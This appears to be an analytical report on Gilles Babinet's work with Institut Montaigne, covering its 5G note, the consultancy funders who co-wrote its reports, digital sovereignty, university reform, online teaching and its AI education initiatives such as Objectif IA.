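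5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, is faster than 4G and responds with less delay. It also lets operators process data close to the antenna instead of in a distant data centre, and divide one physical network into several virtual ones. This last technique, called "network slicing", could give a fleet of driverless cars a guaranteed connection while other customers play video games on the same equipment. The partners use driverless cars as a leading example of why short delays matter, but later mention that such cars are designed to work even without a network connection.

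Their discussion of Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, is more useful. The fear was that a supplier could hide a "back door" in its software and use it to spy on a network or shut it down. Suppliers keep updating their code, so inspecting it once is not enough, and the partners thought it unrealistic to check every update. Operators can still watch the data leaving their networks for signs of a leak. Such monitoring would help against spying but would not stop a supplier from switching the network off.

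Messas and colleagues made five proposals, the first of which was for common European rules on who approves 5G equipment and how. France acted alone in August 2019 with a law that required operators to get the prime minister's authorisation for their 5G equipment. In January 2020 EU countries agreed on a shared set of security measures, but each government still decided for itself which suppliers to restrict. In January 2026 the Commission proposed giving the EU power to require the removal of high-risk suppliers.

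The partners also wanted governments to award 5G frequencies in a way that encouraged fast and secure networks, even if it brought in less money. They pointed to Italy as a warning, because its 2018 auction raised €6.55 billion against a target of €2.5 billion and left operators with heavier debts. France's 2020 sale came close to what they recommended. Each of the four operators could buy a first block of frequencies at a fixed price in return for commitments on coverage and services, and the state raised about €2.8 billion. The French state had already used frequency licences to obtain better mobile coverage, under a 2018 agreement cited in the note.

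The note's third proposal was for specialised companies to own masts and rent them to several operators. The market moved this way without a new policy, and in 2021 the Spanish company Cellnex bought most of the masts used by SFR. The note gives the cost of the extra sites across the EU as €56 million, which must be a slip for €56 billion.

The last two proposals were vaguer. One was to increase support for European research, with competition rules less focused on low prices, and the other was to help companies developing uses of 5G. France announced a funding strategy for 5G in 2021, but new uses have arrived more slowly than the networks. The partners expected "stand-alone" 5G, the version that makes slicing possible, from 2021. In September 2024, Free became the first French operator to offer it to the general public nationwide.

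### Consultancies as authors

Both publications list A.T. Kearney, Cisco and Mazars among the institute's funders. Each firm therefore helped finance the institute while its employees led, costed or wrote the institute's work. The institute's cap on contributions did not limit the influence the firms could gain through this work.

In the 2015 report, the group calls its subject the "Internet of Everything", a phrase Cisco was using in its marketing at the time. The report's evidence on connected cities comes largely from two studies in which Cisco valued the benefits at $8.1 billion for Chicago and $1.4 billion for Copenhagen. Cisco sold the kind of network that the 10% rule would have encouraged towns to buy. A.T. Kearney advised companies on digital change, so it stood to gain business from a forecast that every industry must adapt or disappear.

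Babinet had an interest too, having co-founded Captain Dash, a company that turned its clients' data into dashboards for managers. The 2015 credits show that Vassoyan worked for Cisco, but they list Babinet, the other co-chair, only by his public title, "Digital champion". The institute had named Babinet's companies in its 2011 credits.

The 5G note has a similar problem with its interviews. Of the sixteen people the partners consulted, three worked for Orange and two for Cellnex, whose business was what the third proposal described. The only public official was the head of ARCEP, the telecoms regulator. The partners interviewed no one from a consumer group or from ANSSI, the agency responsible for approving 5G equipment.

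The proposals could still be right. Telecoms engineers and consultants know things that a small think tank does not, and the CNIL employee in the 2015 group may have helped get the regulators' objections included alongside businesses' demands. But the institute asked firms to estimate the size of a market in which they sold services, and neither publication includes an independent check of the figures.

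### Babinet on digital sovereignty

Before the 5G note, Babinet had done work for the institute on digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or region to control the data, networks and software it depends on. The institute's list of publications for 2016 and 2017 has no title on the subject, so the paper he mentioned at the 2021 parliamentary hearing was probably shorter than its usual reports and notes.

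At the hearing, according to the Assemblée nationale record, Babinet distinguished immediate choices from long-term ones. For the present, he defended using the largest cloud providers for health data, though he acknowledged that others could exploit such data for intelligence purposes. In the long term, he wanted Europe to build its own strength in microprocessors, cybersecurity and education. He called for a European defence body independent of NATO with a large cyber component, for research funding modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency, and for a digital version of the Erasmus student exchange programme.

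Françoise Mercadal-Delasalles, his co-president at the CNNum, gave the deputies a stricter definition of sovereignty, as a limit below which a country or company does not hand its vital functions to others. She counted data among those functions, and advised spreading them among several suppliers and keeping enough knowledge to rebuild the systems. Her view addresses a weakness in Babinet's, which is that an organisation that always chooses the best foreign service may never give European suppliers enough customers to catch up. The advantage of Babinet's view is that hospitals and researchers don't have to wait for those suppliers.

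French policy has since moved closer to her position. The Health Data Hub stored its data with Microsoft, which was also one of the institute's funders. A law of May 2024 required the state to protect its most sensitive data from access by foreign authorities when it uses commercial cloud services. In 2025 the government began looking for a provider to replace Microsoft.

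## Universities, social protection, young people and AI: work from 2017 onwards

Two years after the report on data, Babinet co-chaired another working group for the institute, on universities. Institut Montaigne's *Enseignement supérieur et numérique* (2017) makes ten proposals on teaching with digital tools, teaching digital skills, and retraining people during their careers. None includes a cost estimate. Babinet's co-chair was Edouard Husson, a professor and vice-president of the university Paris Sciences et Lettres, and the two signed the preface.

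Only two of the group's thirteen members, Husson and a bioinformatics researcher, worked at universities. Others came from IBM, Microsoft, Cisco, the French cloud company OVH and the consultancy EY, on whose board Babinet sat. The EY employee was the general rapporteur. The group interviewed 38 people, none of them credited as a student or union representative. Two of the 38, Jean-Michel Blanquer and Mounir Mahjoubi, had joined the government by the time the report came out, but neither was responsible for universities.

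### Autonomy and shared data

The group believed universities could not use digital technology well until they had more control over their budgets, staff and courses. Companies were changing in ways nobody fully understood, so universities would have to learn from them directly. That requires local partnerships, which a ministry in Paris is badly placed to organise.

French universities had gained considerable powers since 2007, including control of their payroll. But the ministry then set frameworks for bachelor's degrees in 2011 and 2012, and a national list of master's degrees in 2014. In 2009, a plan to let university presidents adjust academics' teaching hours led to three months of blockades. The government then left the evaluation of academics to the Conseil national des universités, a central body divided by discipline. The European University Association ranked France in the bottom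 third of European systems for autonomy.

The second half of the argument is about data. Universities often reported to the state by emailing spreadsheets, so the two sides had no shared figures to negotiate from. The group's best example of an alternative is the University of Calabria in Italy, which was short of public money in 2014 and discovered that it did not control its own data. Specialists combined its records with information from the web and scientific publishers' databases. Within months, managers could see that the university was among the country's best in computer science research, and that its youngest researchers were building most of its international links. This gave them grounds to spend more on computer science and hire more postdoctoral researchers, and figures to show the ministry.

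The group wanted France to connect all its higher education and research databases within three years. It also suggested a French version of Lattes, a Brazilian database in which researchers update their own records. The state would then use reliable data to simplify its contracts with universities and remove duplicate controls.

These examples support the case for shared data better than the case for autonomy. Calabria built its system under existing Italian rules and during severe budget cuts, and Lattes is a national database. Better data could also help a ministry supervise universities more closely. The group concedes that digital tools favour neither autonomy nor closer supervision, so autonomy would still depend on a political decision.

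Governments have since partly moved in this direction. An order of December 2018 let universities and specialised schools merge under experimental statutes, and the research law of December 2020 reduced the national council's role in appointing professors. Since 2023 the ministry has signed contracts that tie a small part of each university's funding to agreed objectives. In 2024 it chose nine universities to test further autonomy.

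### Access to research

The group also wanted free access to research data. France's academic library agency was spending €172 million over five years on access to the publisher Elsevier's journals, although public money had paid for much of the research in them. The cost of electronic documents for university libraries rose by 458% between 2002 and 2014. Yet the group relied on Elsevier for its rankings, which placed France 12th in the world for publications on big data and 16th for those on digital technology in education.

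Free access would also help people outside universities take part in research. The group admired echOpen, a project to build a medical device for about $100 using designs that anyone could copy. The group called it a stethoscope, but echOpen was developing an ultrasound probe, which explains the usual price of $10,000 to $20,000. The group also regretted the irregular funding of La Paillasse, an open laboratory in Paris. Babinet had helped La Paillasse get its first funding from the mayor's office, but the report doesn't mention this.

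French policy came closest to the group's wishes on open access. A 2016 law had already allowed researchers to post their articles online after a delay. In 2018 the government adopted a national plan that called for open access to all publications from projects funded through public calls for proposals, and in 2022 it opened Recherche Data Gouv, a national repository for research data. University negotiators also obtained a price cut from Elsevier in 2019.

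The group also proposed a new round of state investment in research on "digital sovereignty", but did not suggest an amount. The France 2030 programme, which the government launched in 2021 with €54 billion for many industries, has since paid for work on AI, cloud computing and cybersecurity.

### Online teaching

In 2013 Babinet was enthusiastic about the Stanford course that attracted 160,000 people. Four years later, Institut Montaigne's group was less enthusiastic about MOOCs, free online courses with no limit on enrolment. As few as one in twenty people who enrolled finished the course, and income from certificates did not cover production costs. Since 2011 the number of MOOCs worldwide had grown from about ten to nearly 5,000, but the share of French people who said they trained online had stayed at around 14%. Among those aged 18 to 24, it had fallen from 29% to 22%.

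The group concluded that online material works best alongside tutoring and small-group work. French rules made this difficult. Universities had no settled way to count the time a lecturer spent making an online course, and the ministry's framework required 500 hours of in-person classes a year for a bachelor's degree. The group asked for a national consultation on the universities' economic model, far more periods of leave for academics to redesign their courses, and investment in flexible teaching spaces.

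The French government changed these rules. In 2018 it allowed universities to count online teaching towards a bachelor's degree, and in 2019 it created a period of leave specifically for teaching projects, almost exactly what the group had requested. The Covid-19 lockdown of March 2020 forced every university online within days, without the preparation the group had recommended. The following year the state selected seventeen projects as digital "demonstrators" for other institutions.

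The group treated student dropout less carefully. It placed its hopes in "learning analytics", which means collecting data on how students work to find where they lose attention or make mistakes, so that a teacher can adapt the material to each of them. The main example is Nemesis, a Swiss school for pupils who have dropped out elsewhere, and most of the evidence comes from the school's director. The group claims that dropout can be fought effectively but gives no figures for how his pupils did. In 2013 Babinet had called for independent evaluation of digital programmes in schools, and this example falls well short of that. The group did want more laboratories for research on digital teaching, which could eventually supply the missing evidence.

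### Digital skills and student guidance

The group cites an estimate that French schools trained about 1,500 data scientists a year, while employers needed at least 5,000 in 2017. The European Commission expected 750,000 unfilled digital jobs across the EU by 2020. But several professional bodies had pointed out that unemployment among French computer specialists was above the national average. The group answered that this only showed how far France fell short of its digital potential. A simpler explanation is that many unemployed specialists had skills that employers no longer wanted. If so, retraining them could matter as much as producing more graduates.

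The group cited three private providers as models: Epitech, Simplon.co and École 42, a free coding school in Paris where students learn through projects and from each other. It took their success as a sign of what universities could do with more freedom to experiment. But École 42 is a poor comparison. Around 70,000 people registered to apply, 3,000 reached a four-week trial that took 15 to 17 hours a day, and each intake had a little over 800 students. A French university must accept a much wider range of students, and no change in its management would give it students as determined as École 42's. Epitech's owner, IONIS, was a member of the institute, and the group interviewed an IONIS executive.

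For students in general, the state was replacing its old computing certificates with Pix, an online test of digital skills. The group complained that Pix was only a questionnaire and taught nothing. It wanted volunteer universities to add material that students would work on together. It cited the online game World of Warcraft as a place where people learn to collaborate. The state kept control of Pix, added links to tutorials, and made the certificate compulsory for pupils at the end of lower and upper secondary school.

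The group also sensibly proposed teaching students about data protection and ethics. It called for more research on blockchain, a shared register that many computers store and check, and described it as a possible secure alternative to big data. That comparison is confused, because a blockchain records transactions and does not analyse large data sets.

Guidance was more urgent because the group expected 2.9 million students by 2025, 350,000 more than ten years earlier. France passed 2.9 million by the 2021–22 academic year. The proposal was little more than a list of aims, such as better guidance towards courses that lead to jobs. In 2018 the government introduced Parcoursup, a national platform that gave universities more say over admissions by letting them rank applicants and require weaker ones to take extra classes. It also left many applicants waiting for a place.

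### Lifelong training

Universities played a small part in training adults already at work. The group put their income from this training at less than €400 million a year, or 3% of the market, which implies a market of about €13 billion. Elsewhere the group gives a total of €32 billion, including apprenticeships, which would make the universities' share just over 1%. The government had set a target of €1.5 billion by 2020. François Germinet, a university president whom the group interviewed, thought that nearly €1 billion was possible.

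To reach these sums, the group wanted regional academies of management and digital technology, and more business incubators and laboratories on campuses. Its model was the innovation park at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, which housed about 160 companies. A reasonable argument for universities is that a solid grounding in science and general culture becomes more useful over a career as techniques go out of date faster. But employers often want short courses at short notice, and the group didn't explain in its proposals how universities would compete with the private firms that already sell them.

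Universities' income in 2020 was far below both targets. The main reform was a September 2018 law that gave workers a training account in euros to spend on approved courses and made it easier to open apprenticeship centres. The number of apprentices in higher education more than tripled between 2018 and 2022, but much of this growth was in private schools.

The last of the ten proposals was a European scheme in which students from several countries would take online courses together and receive credits that all their universities recognised, along with a digital diploma supplement and a digital "passport" of their skills. Since 2019 the EU has funded alliances of universities that run joint courses, and in 2021 it introduced digital credentials through Europass, its system for presenting qualifications.

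### Social protection and young people

Babinet was only a contributor to the next two reports. *Protection sociale : une mise à jour vitale* (March 2018) was about making social protection fairer and better suited to everyone who relies on it.

The institute published *Internet : le péril jeune ?* in April 2020, during the first Covid-19 lockdown. According to the summary on Gilles Babinet's site, smartphones had transformed young people's social lives and education, but adults understood little about the effects. Teenagers are hard to study because they try to escape adult supervision and keep moving to new online spaces. They also may not report in surveys what they hide from their parents.

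The report was about training and guiding young people, while French politicians have since concentrated on keeping the youngest off social networks. A July 2023 law required parental consent for users under 15 but never took effect because it conflicted with EU law. In January 2026 the Assemblée nationale voted to ban under-15s from social networks.

### Babinet's 2018 article on AI

In March 2018 Emmanuel Macron announced a €1.5 billion plan for artificial intelligence, based on a report by the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the institute's site, Babinet (2018) welcomed the plan's ambition but criticised its method. Most of its measures relied on French research institutions, and Villani also wanted a framework similar to the American agency DARPA. Babinet doubted that copying the model sixty years later would work, because countries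 that try to catch up in innovation usually fail.

He wanted France to build on open platforms such as GitHub, where programmers share code, and Kaggle, which runs data competitions. He argued that many good ideas now came from people outside universities, and Villani's report did not mention these platforms. His main example is weak. He describes the French researcher Yann LeCun as spending more time with the community around TensorFlow than on traditional research, but TensorFlow is Google's software, and LeCun worked for Facebook, which had a rival tool.

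On jobs, Babinet argued that digital technology could divide highly educated people from everyone else, and employees with stock options from subcontractors in the gig economy. He therefore wanted to spread knowledge of AI as widely as possible. He suggested prizes for popular AI projects and "AI coffees", temporary places across the country where people could learn about the technology. Both would cost a fraction of the €1.5 billion.

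This is a good case for public education but a weaker one for European capacity. Google already owned Kaggle, and Microsoft agreed to buy GitHub about six weeks after the article appeared. Open communities can improve and adapt AI models, but somebody still has to pay for the computers that train them. Babinet seems to have softened his view of DARPA, which he recommended to deputies in 2021 as a model for research funding. The 2018 article doesn't discuss how to regulate AI or make it safe.

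### Objectif IA

Two years later, on 2 April 2020, the institute tried mass education itself by launching Objectif IA, a free introductory course on AI. It did so with the online school OpenClassrooms and the Fondation Abeona, which promotes fairness in data science. French speakers could complete the videos, tutorials and quizzes at home in under six hours and earn a certificate. The course covered what AI can do, how it might change jobs, how to protect personal data, and the ethical questions AI raises.

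Institut Montaigne's *L'IA pour tous, depuis chez soi* (2020) stated the aim of training at least 1% of the French population that year, or more than 650,000 people. ActuIA gave the target as 500,000. Elements of AI, a Finnish course, had the same 1% target in 2018. The institute announced that 190,000 people had already enrolled, but this was the number of staff that companies and public bodies had promised to train, including 25,000 at La Poste, the postal service.

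An undated text from the Paris education authority, Académie de Paris' *Former 1% de la population française aux enjeux de l’intelligence artificielle*, reports that 110,000 people had started the course and 67,000 had finished it, a tenth of the target of 670,000. But about 61% of those who started had finished, compared with the 5% that the 2017 group had reported for some MOOCs. The course was short and many employers were encouraging their staff to take it, which probably explains much of the difference.

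Babinet played a limited part in the course. He is listed under the institute's name as one of twelve people who validated it, alongside researchers and executives from companies such as Axa and Capgemini. Milo Rignell ran the project, according to his Institut Montaigne staff profile, *Milo Rignell*.

The Canadian research organisation CIFAR supported an adaptation of the course in French and English, described in its *Entrez dans le monde de l’intelligence artificielle*. The partners also worked with UNESCO to produce a successor in both languages, according to ActuIA's *Destination AI, a free online course to understand and demystify AI*. This five-hour course follows an AI project from the inside and introduces machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a person.

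Learners now have other free options, including a video course on deep learning from the CNRS and Université Grenoble Alpes and a course on AI and society on the national platform FUN, both listed in MIAI Cluster's *Open training resources in AI*.

### AI work by others, and Babinet's work elsewhere

Other people have led the institute's recent work on AI. Rignell has been in charge of its digital projects since 2022, focusing particularly on safe and trustworthy AI, and wrote *Pour une Autorité française de l’IA* (Institut Montaigne, 2024), a note calling for a French AI authority. *IA en entreprise* (Institut Montaigne, 2026), a guide to using AI in companies, doesn't list Babinet among its authors or in its acknowledgements.

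The institute's website now lists him as a "Former Advisor on Digital Issues" in the byline of his 2018 article. The institute must have added this label later, since he was still its digital adviser when the 5G note came out in May 2019. The label is the clearest sign that his formal role there has ended, but it doesn't show when.

In public debates on AI from 2024, Babinet usually appeared as co-president of the CNNum. OFCE's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2024) records him with that title at a research seminar in Paris on 2 February 2024. According to the Assemblée nationale record, the Senate's foresight delegation also heard him in that role for its work on AI in public services. Deputies later heard him in the same role at a round table on technology and democracy.

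The CNNum also ran Café IA, a national programme of local discussions about AI that closely resembles the "AI coffees" of Babinet's 2018 article. Jean Cattan, the council's secretary general, headed the programme, according to the College of Europe's *Jean Cattan*. Babinet's book *Green IA* (2024), on AI and the climate, was also separate from his work for the institute.
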